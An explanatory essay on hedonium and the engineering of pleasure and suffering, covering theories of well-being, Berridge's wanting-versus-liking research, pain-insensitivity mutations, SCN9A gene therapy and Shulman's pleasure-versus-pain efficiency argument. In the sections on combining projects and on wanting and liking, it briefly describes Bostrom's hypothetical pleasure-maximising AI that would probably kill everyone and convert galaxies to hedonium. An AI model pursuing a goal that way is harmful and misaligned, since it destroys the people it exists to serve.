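# Hedonium and the control of pleasure and suffering in a post-human civilisation

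## What is hedonium, and what would it mean to control pleasure and suffering?

Pain drives an animal away from injury, and pleasure draws it towards food and mates. Over hundreds of millions of years, natural selection spread the feelings that helped genes to copy themselves, whether or not those feelings made the animal happy. The British philosopher David Pearce observes in *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) that sadness and anxiety are often good for our genes even though they are bad for us. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), raises the possibility that selection favoured a bias towards cheerfulness because people who seemed to be flourishing were more popular.

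Unlike evolution, someone who designs a mind from scratch could in principle set the *hedonic tone* of its experiences, meaning how good or bad they feel to that mind, with no regard to reproduction. A *post-human civilisation*, a society whose members have changed or been designed far beyond present human biology, might be able to do this for all its members. The easiest cases would be *digital minds*, which run on computing hardware and which engineers might copy from a brain or write afresh. Bostrom expects software to alter such minds as drugs and neurosurgery alter brains, but more easily. An observer could then infer little about a digital worker's feelings from its hours or surroundings, because "hedonic state would be a matter of choice". Designers may also be able to choose whether a mind feels anything, since Bostrom adds that complex artificial agents may work better without pleasure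 or pain, guided by an explicit representation of their goals.

### Hedonium, dolorium and utilitronium

The extreme use of this power would be to make *hedonium*. Carl Shulman's *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012) defines it as *computronium*, an imagined material that computes as efficiently as physics allows, optimised to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy. *Dolorium* is the equivalent for pain. Shulman took the names from "hedonistic" and "dolorous", and his default guess is that a joule can produce as much pleasure as pain. Both definitions use welfare per unit of energy, which he also writes as "hedons per joule". A hedon is a notional unit of pleasure that nobody can measure today, but the ratio still shows that the designer wants the most feeling from a fixed amount of energy, whatever the resulting mind looks like.

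*Utilitronium* is a broader term than hedonium. Its entry on the wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, defines it as relatively homogeneous matter optimised for maximum utility, as judged by the values of whoever wants the matter arranged. For an agent that cares only about paperclips, utilitronium is paperclips, which feel nothing. For a hedonistic utilitarian, it is hedonium, which is why many writers treat the words as synonyms. The entry adds that no uniform arrangement of matter would be best for anyone with more complicated values. A *utilitronium shockwave* is the conversion of all reachable matter into utilitronium as fast as possible, spreading outwards at nearly the speed of light.

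EA Forum's *Hedonium*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, credits Shulman with introducing the word "hedonium". The idea is older than the word, and contributors to LessWrong had been calling it "orgasmium". By January 2011 they were arguing about whether it deserved an entry separate from utilitronium. One of them wanted to keep the two apart because orgasmium must be sentient, while utilitronium need not be.

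### Three kinds of control

People who talk about controlling pleasure and suffering can have very different projects in mind. It helps to picture today's range of hedonic tone as a scale from −10, the worst agony, to +10, with 0 being neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

Abolishing suffering means eliminating every experience below zero on the scale from suffering to pleasure, without necessarily raising the top. Parents might, for example, choose a genome for their daughter that leaves her unable to feel agony or despair. Pearce thinks genetic engineering will make suffering a choice, and he wants suffering eliminated in all sentient creatures. He predicts that the world's last unpleasant experience will be an event with a precise date. The daughter would still need something to make her pull her hand away from a hot pan.

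Raising the whole range means shifting the scale upwards, say to between +20 and +40, while keeping the differences within it. A composer's worst working day would then feel better than any hour anyone has lived so far, but she could still tell that one draft pleases her less than another, and go back to fix it. Pearce calls such differences "gradients of bliss" and wants them to serve the functions that pain serves now. He points to *hyperthymic* people, whose ordinary mood is unusually high without being manic. He also argues that euphoria driven by the brain chemical dopamine tends to strengthen motivation, so on his account the composer would work harder than composers do now.

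*No Easy Eutopia* mentions in passing one example of hedonium, a computer the size of a sugar cube that runs a single brief and simple experience of bliss (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025). In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines an AI whose only final goal is pleasure (quoted in Pablo Stafforini, *Hedonium*). To get more pleasure from the same hardware, the AI simulates a brain's reward circuitry but leaves out memory, sensory perception, language and executive function, the capacity to plan and control one's actions. It models the circuitry coarsely, skipping the detail of individual neurons wherever its definition of pleasure allows. It looks up stored answers instead of repeating common computations, and it might let many minds share most of their underlying machinery. The resulting minds have no friends or projects, and the AI makes as many copies of them as the available matter permits.

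The wired rat is a familiar example that falls somewhere between the composer and the cube. Researchers have implanted electrodes in rats' pleasure centres and given them a lever to switch on the current, and the rats press it for days, ignoring food and sleep. The human version is called "wireheading". Pearce complains that readers take the wired rat to represent his whole programme, when wireheading would be "only one item taken from a very large menu". The rat also still has a body and a whole brain, most of which a maker of hedonium would consider unnecessary.

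A civilisation could combine these projects. *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* suggests a compromise in which the shockwave converts only matter outside the inhabited region, while the minds inside live on gradients of bliss. It argues that most people today would not mind if someone converted a rock on the far side of the moon. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that an AI that maximised pleasure would probably kill everyone, because human brains produce pleasure inefficiently. He would therefore keep the Milky Way as a preserve and convert the other hundred billion galaxies to hedonium, which he considers "consistent with placing great weight on morality". The mathematician Olle Häggström would also prefer the preserve, but in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014) he doubts this claim. Keeping a preserve changes only what happens inside it, where it might mean 10^24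 thriving beings in place of 10^45 happier ones. He suggests that bliss elsewhere no more excuses this choice than the survival of seven billion other people excuses a murder.

### What makes a life go well

Whether any of these projects is worth pursuing depends on what well-being is. Philosophers have three main accounts of it. The differences between them rarely matter in ordinary life, because money, education and health tend to make people feel better, get them more of what they want and open the way to things like knowledge and friendship. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that this agreement depends on present circumstances. A civilisation that designs its members can supply any one of these three benefits without the others.

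*Hedonism* is the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experience makes a life go well or badly. In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (2016), Ben Bramble says this means that any two beings who felt the same pleasures and pains over their lives must be equally well off in those lives as wholes. He notes a possible objection, that this wording also fits "dolorism", the view that pain makes a life go better and pleasure makes it go worse. For a hedonist, if the cube feels better than the composer, it is better off, hour for hour, and her music doesn't change that.

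On the *preference-satisfaction* theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. This can conflict with hedonism. In *Unhappiness pill, in response to Anders Sandberg* (2009), Arepo, a contributor to the utilitarian forum Felicifia, imagines a procedure that lengthens life by 10% and makes every later year 15% less happy. For someone whose happiness would otherwise be level, total happiness falls by roughly 6.5% (1.10 × 0.85 = 0.935). Arepo expects that many people would sign up anyway, since evolution made us cling to life. A hedonist has to call that a mistake, but someone who counts satisfied preferences may not. Designed minds add a further difficulty, because a designer can satisfy their preferences by changing what they want instead of improving their circumstances. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that future people could engineer themselves and their offspring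 to be highly satisfied with circumstances that are mediocre compared with what was possible.

*Objective list* theorists hold that some things are good for people in themselves, whether or not anyone enjoys or wants them. The list usually includes pleasure, knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty. On this view, a future filled with what Moorhouse and MacAskill call "happiness machines", blissful beings with no meaningful autonomy or growth, might lose almost everything of value. They also say that if conscious experience is all that matters, a future rich in art, striving and love could be a tremendous waste of resources that might have run happiness machines.

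People who agree about well-being can still disagree about how to add it up. In a note of July 1822 to *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Jeremy Bentham explained that his principle makes the greatest happiness of all those affected the proper end of human action. *Classical utilitarianism*, which descends from that idea, holds that the best outcome has the greatest sum of pleasure minus pain, with equal weight on both. A *suffering-focused view* is any view that gives preventing suffering more weight than creating happiness. If a civilisation makes ten units of pleasure and one of pain, a classical utilitarian scores it at +9. Someone who counts each unit of pain twenty times over scores it at −10 and would rather it had never existed. Shulman proposes to distinguish the two camps by how much dolorium they would accept in exchange for a given amount of hedonium.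 Negative utilitarians hold the most extreme suffering-focused view, that the only aim is to reduce suffering. Pearce, though known for his talk of bliss, defends his programme partly on negative utilitarian grounds. The disagreement has large practical consequences. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that, from some suffering-focused perspectives, settling other star systems could be a catastrophe however the settlers divided them up.

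### How the idea developed

The ambition to maximise pleasure as a physical quantity goes back at least to the economist F. Y. Edgeworth. In an 1881 passage that Stafforini also reprints in *Hedonium*, Edgeworth compared the movements of souls to those of particles and hoped that they might realise "the maximum energy of pleasure". He had no engineering in mind, whereas Pearce's 1995 manifesto proposed using genetics, drugs and nanotechnology to make living creatures happier over the next thousand years or so.

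In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argued that advanced technology could sustain a vast population of happy people across the accessible universe, so each year of delay prevents an enormous number of lives worth living. He advised utilitarians to put safety before speed, because settling the universe at all matters more than settling it soon. He assumed that the future people would be happy, but questioned this assumption in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), where he considered whether competition among post-human beings might favour ones that lack the experiences humans value, or lack consciousness altogether.

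Much of the thinking that followed took place on blogs and forums. The forum Felicifia ran from late 2006 to the mid-2010s, and EA Forum's *Felicifia* lists Shulman, Toby Ord and Brian Tomasik among its contributors. Shulman published two essays on his blog in 2012. The March essay defined hedonium and dolorium. A reader soon copied over a comment from a Felicifia thread on dystopias, which raised the worry that rivals might threaten to make dolorium to extort resources from hedonists. Shulman asked in the September essay, *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*, how far a civilisation that cares about happy lives would fall behind one that cares only about expanding. *Superintelligence* brought hedonium to a much wider readership two years later.

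Forethought's essay series *Better Futures*, which includes *No Easy Eutopia*, returned to these themes in 2025. The series focuses on improving the value of the future if humanity survives, rather than the chance that it survives. Moorhouse and MacAskill define a *near-best future* as one with at least 90% of the value of the best future that humanity could feasibly reach. They conclude that such futures are a narrow target on most plausible moral views. The ways they list of missing it include acting on the wrong theory of well-being and striking the wrong balance between happiness and suffering.

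One question is who would choose what. A post-human civilisation may contain many *factions*, groups of people or minds that share an aim and control resources. A faction of negative utilitarians would want something very different from one that rents out digital workers. A second question is how much depends on their choices, and in particular whether Shulman is right that optimised matter would outweigh everything else a civilisation does.

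## How far can pleasure and suffering be edited?

Both questions assume that someone can set hedonic tone to a chosen level, which nobody has yet done for a whole mind. Researchers have made animals and a few patients work hard for an electric current to the brain, drugs produce euphoria that soon wears off, and geneticists have found families who feel almost no pain. Each case involves a change to one part of the system, and the parts are more separate than a single scale from −10 to +10 suggests.

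### Electrodes, wanting and liking

In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats kept returning to the place in a box where they had received electric current to the brain, as *A new approach to assess gambling-like behavior in laboratory rats* recounts. Later experimenters got the most reliable results from the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres that runs through the reward system. *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making* found that 18 rats chose more consistently and accurately for stimulation than for food.

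Newer methods can excite a single type of cell. In *Phasic excitation of ventral tegmental dopamine neurons*, eight mice could press an active or an inactive lever. For the first two half-hour sessions, pressing the active lever only switched on a light above it. From the third session, each press also triggered about half a second of light pulses that excited dopamine neurons in the midbrain. The mice pressed the active lever more and more until about the fifth session, then levelled off. They pressed the inactive lever far less.

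The human cases are few and hard to interpret. In 1972 the American psychiatrist Robert Heath gave a young gay man a button that sent current into his brain, as part of a notorious attempt to make him heterosexual. The man pressed it more than a thousand times in a three-hour session and protested when staff disconnected him. In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman who had an electrode in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain. She stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to adjust the current. *Wireheading Done Right*, a 2016 essay on the blog Qualia Computing, claims that people who already feel good can leave the button alone. That may be true, but most people who have had such electrodes were ill.

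The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has argued that all this pressing may reveal desire more than pleasure. To tell the two apart, he used facial reactions, which do not depend on how hard an animal works. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter tastes. In 1991 Berridge and Elliot Valenstein found that electrodes that made rats eat greedily did not increase their lip-licking. In 1998 Berridge and Terry Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine in rats' reward pathways. The rats would then have starved without tube feeding, yet they still licked their lips at sugar. Berridge calls the two processes "wanting" and "liking". Dopamine drives wanting, while liking depends more on a few small spots in the brain. One is about a cubic millimetre of the rat's nucleus accumbens, where opioid drugs increase lip-licking.

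On this reading, Heath's patient is weaker evidence for engineered bliss than he seems. Heath reported that the current gave the man feelings of pleasure and warmth, but Berridge points out that Heath never quotes him as saying that it felt good. A similar doubt applies to Pearce's claim in HedWeb's *abolitionist project* that self-stimulation is just as rewarding after two days as after two minutes. Experimenters measured this by the pressing, so they know only that the wanting lasts. The pleasure-maximising AI in *Superintelligence* could make the same mistake if it copied the circuit that rats work hardest to stimulate, and might fill galaxies with craving rather than pleasure.

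### Why mood drifts back

Another obstacle for drugs is that a person's mood tends to return to a *hedonic set point*, the level around which it normally fluctuates. Pearce compares the mechanism to a thermostat. Suppose someone with a set point of 0 starts taking a drug that adds 6 points.

1. Her mood jumps to +6.
2. Her brain starts to compensate. The drug has less effect with each use, and circuits that produce the opposite feeling become more active. The same dose now takes her to +4, and later to +1.
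3. When the compensation reaches 6 points, her mood is back at 0, although she still takes the drug.
4. She stops. The compensation outlasts the drug, and her mood falls to −6.
5. The compensation fades, and she returns to 0.

In symbols, mood is *m = b + s − c*, where *b* is the set point, *s* the stimulus and *c* the compensation. The compensation grows while *m* is above *b* and shrinks while *m* is below it, so the system can settle only where *m = b*, which means that *c = s*. A larger dose therefore produces a higher peak and a worse withdrawal but leaves the resting level unchanged. Changing *b* moves the resting level itself, so with a set point of +30, the same feedback would bring someone back up to +30 after a bad day.

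Real brains are more complicated than this, but experiments support the outline. *Decreases in Brain Reward Function Reflect Nicotine- and Methamphetamine-Withdrawal Aversion in Rats* used self-stimulation to measure reward function in 72 rats, and found that it fell during withdrawal from either drug. *Wireheading Done Right* describes a statistical model of human mood by Oravecz, Tuerlinckx and Vandekerckhove, in which mood fluctuates randomly but tends to return to a "home base" that differs from person to person and shifts with the hour of the day.

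The evidence that the effects of life events on happiness fade is weaker than its fame suggests. Pearce says that even lottery winners lose their joy in winning. The best-known study, by Philip Brickman and colleagues in 1978, compared 22 winners with 22 other people and found no significant difference in happiness, but it did not follow anyone from before the win to after it. *Wireheading Done Right* also describes a search for exceptions in the mood updates of hundreds of thousands of social network users, who chose from 176 emotion words. People who chose "blessed", "blissful" or "loved" tended to stay in good moods for longer than the general pattern predicted, and many of them gave religious reasons. These users may have had happier dispositions to begin with.

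Pearce would value a drug that changed the set point far more than one that overrode it. His favourite precedent dates from the early 1950s, when doctors gave iproniazid to tuberculosis patients at an American sanatorium. After a few weeks many of them became exceptionally happy, though most had not been depressed before. Pearce says they developed no tolerance to this effect, and credits a slow readjustment of the receptors on their nerve cells. The evidence is anecdotal, and later antidepressants have not made a population of healthy people euphoric. He expects drugs to serve as a stopgap until gene therapy can change the set point.

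### People who feel no pain

Some people are born unable to feel pain, which makes removing pain easier to study than adding bliss. Damage to the body produces a small voltage change in nerve cells called nociceptors. A sodium channel called Nav1.7, which is encoded by the gene SCN9A, amplifies this change until the cell fires and sends a signal towards the brain. *Engineered zinc finger repressors induce a prolonged and selective repression of SCN9A* (Samie, Parman and colleagues, 2026) notes that mutations which make the channel overactive cause severe pain disorders. Mutations that disable it cause congenital insensitivity to pain but leave movement and thought intact.

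A child born unable to feel pain can begin injuring herself in infancy. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* describes a British girl who, at six months old, bit her fingers while teething and showed no distress. She later scraped her feet while learning to walk and ulcerated her tongue. At four she broke a bone in her foot. Because she did not seem to be in pain, doctors mistook the redness for a skin infection, and weeks passed before anyone took an X-ray. By five she had stopped biting her fingers, after adults had taught her and reasoned with her. The sight of blood still upset her, so her insensitivity to pain had not made her immune to distress.

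Adults have similar histories. *Functional confirmation that the R1488* variant in SCN9A results in complete loss-of-function* describes a woman who felt no pain from burns, fractures, appendicitis or childbirth. Her son and sister had the same condition, and all three lacked a sense of smell. But the woman remembered one tension headache, and her sister had felt some pain since adolescence, including in her bowels, so the mutation evidently does not block all pain. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Case Report*, link another patient's SCN9A mutation to the destruction of bones and joints. *A novel SCN9A splicing mutation in a compound heterozygous girl* reports that injuries accumulate and shorten children's lives across the various genetic forms of the condition. *SCN9A variant in a family of mixed breed dogs* describes two littermates with the same kinds of fractures and burns.

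### The woman who rarely worries

The case that most excites abolitionists is that of Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) describes her without naming her. At 66, after a hand operation that is normally very painful, she took only paracetamol and rated her pain at 0 out of 10 until she went home the next day. After a hip replacement the year before, she had rated it at 0 apart from a single 1. She scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. She also reported long-standing memory lapses, such as losing words in mid-sentence.

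Habib and colleagues found that she has a common variant of FAAH, a gene for an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, one of the body's own cannabis-like chemicals. She also has a rare deletion in a neighbouring stretch of DNA that they named FAAH-OUT. Her blood held about 70% more anandamide than that of four comparison subjects, and roughly three times as much of two related chemicals. Her son has the deletion without the common variant, and feels less pain than most people but more than she does. In *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity* (2023), Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues reported that making the same deletion in human kidney cells roughly halved FAAH activity, measured by the gene's transcripts.

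This mechanism is plausible, but one patient cannot show that the two changes caused her temperament. The common variant alone does seem to have a modest effect. The review *FAAH rs324420 Polymorphism* cites a study of about 900 women who had breast cancer surgery, in which the 72 with two copies of the variant were less sensitive to cold pain. However, Astral Codex Ten's *Profile* (2024) of a group inspired by Cameron reports that a Twitter user searched the UK Biobank, a large health database, and found several people with both of her changes but no unusual resistance to pain. If this informal analysis holds up, something else in her genome or her life must account for much of the difference.

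Trials of drugs that block the FAAH enzyme have also disappointed. Mikaeili and colleagues report that none of these drugs had reached the clinic by 2023. In 2016 one of the drugs killed a volunteer and put five more in hospital, though later work blamed its effects on targets other than FAAH. The Far Out Initiative's *An Update* (2026), by the group in the *Profile*, emphasises a Pfizer compound that raised anandamide about tenfold but did not relieve arthritis pain. Cameron's own level was less than twice normal, so anandamide in the blood is unlikely to explain her condition by itself. The group had hoped to reproduce her condition with drugs or gene editing, but has now abandoned the plan. It argues that her brain developed under altered chemistry, and that no treatment in adulthood can reproduce that development. The argument is reasonable but untested. It would also mean that an embryo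 is easier to edit than an adult.

### Turning pain down

Gene therapy for pain has meanwhile reached human trials, with much narrower aims. Samie and colleagues at the company Sangamo designed a protein that binds to the gene SCN9A and reduces its activity without cutting the DNA. A harmless virus delivers the gene for the protein into the fluid around the spine. In mice with a nerve injury, a single dose cut SCN9A activity by about 70% in nerve clusters of the lower back and neck. Four weeks later, treated mice withdrew their paws at about the same force as mice that had undergone surgery without nerve injury. In monkeys, the version meant for humans still reduced SCN9A activity by 50% after six months, with no dose-limiting toxicity.

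Clinical Trials Finder lists a trial of this treatment, ST-503, with 27 participants and a start date of 4 December 2025. The trial is for people with small fibre neuropathy, a disease of fine nerve fibres, whose pain has not responded to other drugs. CRISPR Medicine News describes it as the first test in humans, mainly of safety and secondarily of pain relief. In October 2025, a rival company, Encoded Therapeutics, announced results in monkeys for a different way of suppressing SCN9A, and planned to move towards trials in 2026.

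These projects aim to bring an excessive signal down to normal. An earlier team at UC San Diego also suppressed SCN9A in mice without cutting the gene, and one of its researchers, Moreno, told the university that "you wouldn't want to permanently lose the ability to feel pain". Proposals to remove that ability altogether mostly concern animals. Faunalytics' *Pain, Animal Research, And Genetic (Dis)Enhancement* summarises a case for editing laboratory animals so that they cannot suffer, and in 2024 the Far Out Initiative hoped to do the same for livestock. It now plans to use ultrasound in humans to calm four brain circuits that it associates with chronic suffering, while preserving responses to real danger. This research programme is still seeking funding.

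### Could a smaller pleasure do the work of pain?

To prevent the injuries, Pearce proposes gradients of bliss, in which hedonic tone still varies but always stays above zero. The table below adds 30 to each value on the present scale, which gives the composer's range of +20 to +40. The figures for the moments are invented.

| Moment | Present tone | Shifted tone |
|---|---|---|
| Hand on a hot stove | −9 | +21 |
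| Burnt hand under the cold tap | −3 | +27 |
| Ordinary evening | 0 | +30 |
| Good news from a friend | +6 | +36 |

The cook gains 6 points in either column by moving her hand from the stove to the tap. Adding the same number to every option's score changes neither the order of the options nor the gaps between them, so a mind that always picks what will feel best acts as before.

The two columns do lead to different choices when an option affects how long a mind is conscious. A patient who would be at −8 during surgery prefers an anaesthetic, because unconsciousness counts as 0. After the shift the operation feels like +22, so she may ask the surgeon to leave her awake. Every further hour of life is also worth at least 20 points to her, which might make her more careful about staying alive than people are now.

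The fracture hardly changed how the girl with the broken foot felt, whereas a shifted child would drop from +30 to perhaps +22 and would have a reason to stop walking. Her case therefore doesn't refute the idea, but it does show that knowing about damage is a poor substitute for feeling worse, since it took adults years to persuade her not to bite her fingers. *Profile* adds that some people with these conditions notice pain without minding it, and that they too are in danger as children.

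Abolitionists often cite Cameron as their best evidence, but her case supports them less than they suggest. The Far Out Initiative says that she escaped the self-injury of other pain-insensitive people. However, Habib and colleagues record numerous burns and cuts, some of which she noticed only when she smelled her own flesh burning, and multiple scars on her arms and hands. Her hip degenerated severely without hurting. If a drop in pleasure had warned her of injury as pain does, the failing joint should have made her feel noticeably worse than usual. Her life shows that someone can be cheerful, work and raise children with very little pain, but it does not show that anything replaced pain as a warning.

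No one knows whether a fall from +30 to +21 would seize a person's attention. Pain interrupts whatever someone is doing, but people at a good party often put up with shoes that pinch. A designer could make the drop more gripping, so that the cook can think only of getting her hand off the stove. A sceptic may then say that she is in pain and that the designer has merely relabelled it. Pearce could reply, drawing on Berridge's experiments, that if wanting and liking are separate processes, the cook might feel an overwhelming urge to move her hand while still feeling wonderful. No one has created such a state or found a person who lives in it.

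As a mechanical fallback, Pearce also told Farsight that an implant could automatically pull a person's hand off a hot stove, with a manual override. This would deal with burns, but a hip that wears out over ten years calls for a change of habits, which no reflex can provide.

The example also assumes that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of one scale with equal steps. The philosopher Ole Martin Moen defends the single scale in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*. But losing Nav1.7 removes most pain without bringing people any closer to bliss, so shifting the range may require separate changes to pain and pleasure. Gómez-Emilsson (2019) disputes the equal steps in *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain*, arguing from a small pilot survey that the worst pains are orders of magnitude worse than mild ones. If he is right, the gap between −9 and −3 is far larger than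 the gap between −3 and +3, and adding 30 would not preserve what each difference feels like.

### What carries over to designed minds

A digital copy of a brain would remove many of these practical difficulties. The Far Out Initiative's early gene therapy would have been difficult to get into cells or across the blood-brain barrier. An engineer could alter any receptor in a digital copy directly, undo the change, and even rerun a childhood under different chemistry. She would still need to know what to alter, and nobody has identified the physical quantity in a living brain that corresponds to *b*.

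She would also have to decide whether the copy feels anything. Functionalists hold that a mind consists in the organisation of its processes, so silicon organised like a brain would feel what the brain feels. John Searle objected that simulating a process does not reproduce its effects, just as a simulated storm leaves nobody wet. Pearce doubts that digital computers can be conscious, because he thinks they cannot bind many small events into one experience. If he is right, a galaxy of hedonium made from digital hardware would contain no pleasure. Asking the copy would not settle the dispute, because a faithful copy of a happy person runs the same computations that produce the person's words, and so will say that it is happy whether or not it feels anything.

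For a mind written from scratch, a further problem is that reward may not correspond to pleasure or pain. Many artificial agents learn from a *reward signal*, a number that measures how well the program is doing. It is unsafe to read high numbers as pleasure and negative ones as pain, because shifting the whole range of rewards can leave the best behaviour unchanged. Suppose an agent runs indefinitely and gives each step's reward 90% of the weight of the one before. Adding 30 to every reward raises the value of every possible plan by 30 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 300, so the ranking of plans and the best behaviour stay the same. If reward were hedonic tone, a programmer could turn an agony of −9 into a bliss of +21 by editing one constant, and no observer could tell from the agent's later behaviour.

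Berridge's experiments on rats are a second reason for doubt. The dopamine system is the part of the brain that most resembles a reward signal, because its cells respond to the difference between the reward an animal expected and the one it got. Dopamine drives learning and motivation, yet rats with almost none still seem to enjoy sugar. An artificial agent might likewise learn and be motivated without liking anything, or its pleasure might depend on something other than the number its programmers called reward. Calculating Shulman's "hedons per joule" requires a count of hedons, which can't be obtained from an agent's behaviour or its reward signal.

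## Does intense pleasure cost as much to produce as intense pain?

Nobody yet knows how many hedons a joule could produce, but we may not need that number to compare pleasure with pain. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman argues that a joule could probably produce about as much pleasure as pain. If so, a hedonist should welcome the settlement of the galaxy as long as the settlers make somewhat more hedonium than dolorium.

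### Why Shulman expects H to equal D

His argument starts from how little feeling there is on Earth compared with what is physically possible. Animal nervous systems run on a minute fraction of the Sun's output. Efficient computers could run copies of them on much less energy, and a designer could then strip out whatever adds nothing to the pleasure or pain. A civilisation that spent a substantial share of a galaxy's energy in this way would produce so much feeling that the people and animals on its planets would barely affect the total. Shulman expects even computers built for other purposes to matter orders of magnitude less. A hedonist can therefore approximate the value of the galaxy as

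net pleasure ≈ (expected hedonium × *H*) − (expected dolorium × *D*)

where *H* is the pleasure that a joule produces in hedonium and *D* is the pain that a joule produces in dolorium.

Shulman's default assumption is that *H = D*. A pleasure may need a mind that can reflect on it, remember it and act on it, but so may a pain, and these abilities should take the same resources in both cases. He accepts that the worst human pains may be stronger than the best human pleasures, but attributes this to natural selection, which shaped both feelings to guide animals towards reproducing. A designer of hedonium doesn't need to guide behaviour and can make the pleasure as intense as possible.

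If *H = D*, only the amounts of hedonium and dolorium matter. Shulman thinks that even weak benevolence could lead to more hedonium than dolorium. Selfishness could too, if some agents turned themselves or their copies into hedonium for the pleasure of it.

### How a heavier weight on pain changes the total

Someone with a suffering-focused view can multiply each unit of pain by a moral weight *w*. If a civilisation spends a share *h* of its energy on hedonium and a share *d* on dolorium, the total is proportional to *hH − wdD*, which is positive only if

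*h/d > w × D/H*

Suppose the civilisation uses 2% of its energy for hedonium and 0.5% for dolorium, perhaps because one faction carried out a threat. Then *h/d* is 4. In the table, one unit of the total is the pleasure produced by using 1% of the energy for hedonium.

| Moral weight *w* | *D/H* | *w × D/H* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | +1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | −1 |
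| 20 | 1 | 20 | −8 |

The sign depends only on the product of *w*, which is a moral judgement, and *D/H*, which is a matter of engineering. Shulman proposes sorting utilitarians by how much dolorium they would accept for a given amount of hedonium. The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2017) objects that two people who would accept different amounts might disagree about ethics or about hardware, and we could not tell which from their answers. For those who believe that no pleasure can make up for extreme pain, no finite *w* is high enough, and even a little dolorium of the worst kind makes the whole galaxy bad.

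### Why pain may be stronger in animals

A young gazelle killed by a lion loses every offspring she might have had, while a successful mating gains her one pregnancy at most. Natural selection should therefore have made deadly injury more aversive than sex is attractive. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* (2022), Magnus Vinding considers the counterexample of a man who gains great power and fathers a huge number of children, and who may thereby gain more than an average man loses by dying. Vinding thinks the asymmetry still holds, because the powerful man has to succeed many times, while dying once would end his chances of having more children.

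However, the gazelle gains as much by escaping the lion as she would lose by getting caught. *Why would evolution favor more bad?* uses a similar case, about a snake, to argue that bad outcomes can be worse than good outcomes are good only if both are measured from some default. The essay suggests that the default is roughly what the animal expects. On most mornings a gazelle expects to survive, so she feels little when she does and terrible when she is attacked. If so, terrible experiences should also be rare, and the total pleasure and pain in the ancestral environment may have roughly cancelled out.

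*Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* (Groff and Ng, 2019) corrects an earlier model of Ng's and shows how enjoyment and suffering could evolve to differ in intensity even if both take the same resources to produce. In the model, an animal enjoys succeeding at reproduction and suffers if it fails, and selection makes the gap between the two feelings as wide as a fixed supply of resources allows. In the paper's example, putting an amount *C* of resources into either feeling produces an intensity of ln(*αC* + 1), where *α* is a constant, so each additional unit of intensity takes more resources than the last. With *n* failures for every success, the best allocation makes enjoyment stronger than suffering by ln *n*. If only one animal in ten fails, *n* is 1/9 and ln *n* is about −2.2, so suffering is stronger by 2.2 units. The difference comes entirely from how often each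 feeling occurs, because more resources can go into a feeling that the animal seldom has to produce.

*Don’t overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* (2026) warns against relying on such models, because selection can only modify the bodies animals already have. It adds that an animal in chronic pain can often still reproduce, while one in chronic bliss would probably stop doing what it needs to do to survive.

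In *Hedonic asymmetries*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2020) gives a related explanation for why lasting bliss is so hard to achieve. An animal whose brain wrongly punishes it for approaching a harmless bush misses some berries, but one whose brain wrongly rewards it for staring at a stone may stare until it starves. Selection has therefore closed off easy routes to great pleasure, for instance through boredom, but there has been much less selection pressure to close off routes to great pain. The wired rat shows what happens when an experimenter opens a new route to reward. Christiano thinks it possible, though unlikely, that no mind could have experiences as good as the worst are bad. One reader objected that where success depends on following a narrow path, an animal that wrongly fears the path also loses a great deal.

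Psychologists widely accept the broad principle that bad is stronger than good, but Corns (2018), in *Rethinking the Negativity Bias*, argues on philosophical grounds that researchers should reject it. Even if pain does dominate in animals, each of these explanations accounts for it without assuming that a joule produces more pain than pleasure. They defend Shulman's default against an obvious counterexample but give no positive reason to believe it. Vinding complains that Shulman says "by symmetry" without justifying the symmetry.

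### Are good states harder to make?

The writer Gwern raised a different objection in the comments on Shulman's essay. Far more arrangements of a body's matter are deadly than healthy, so he saw no reason to expect as many pleasant states of mind as painful ones. He added that stimulating a nerve in a limb can easily cause horrific pain, whereas pleasure is difficult to induce. He also argued that if pleasure is an orderly (low-entropy) state, creating and maintaining it should use up more of the limited supply of usable energy than pain would.

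Shulman answered that it is the healthy organism that is orderly. Evolution attached pain to damage, but an engineer need not copy that link. He explained the nerves in a similar way. An injury happens in one place, where a simple sensor can detect it, while good things are harder to identify and so have less direct connections to pleasure. Gwern replied that if a mind has goals for the outside world and accurate information about it, it can feel fulfilled only once the world is in good order, which takes a lot of resources. That would be true of a mind that wanted to end a famine, but hedonium needs no such goals, so the reply matters more to people who think that well-being requires real achievements.

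The rarity of good states makes a good design harder to find. Very few possible computer programs play chess well, but once someone has written one, running it takes no more energy than running a bad program that performs the same number of operations. Hedonium might be harder to maintain, however. If small faults disrupted bliss but not agony, hedonium would need extra circuits to correct errors, and *H* would fall below *D*. Nobody has shown that pleasure is fragile in this way.

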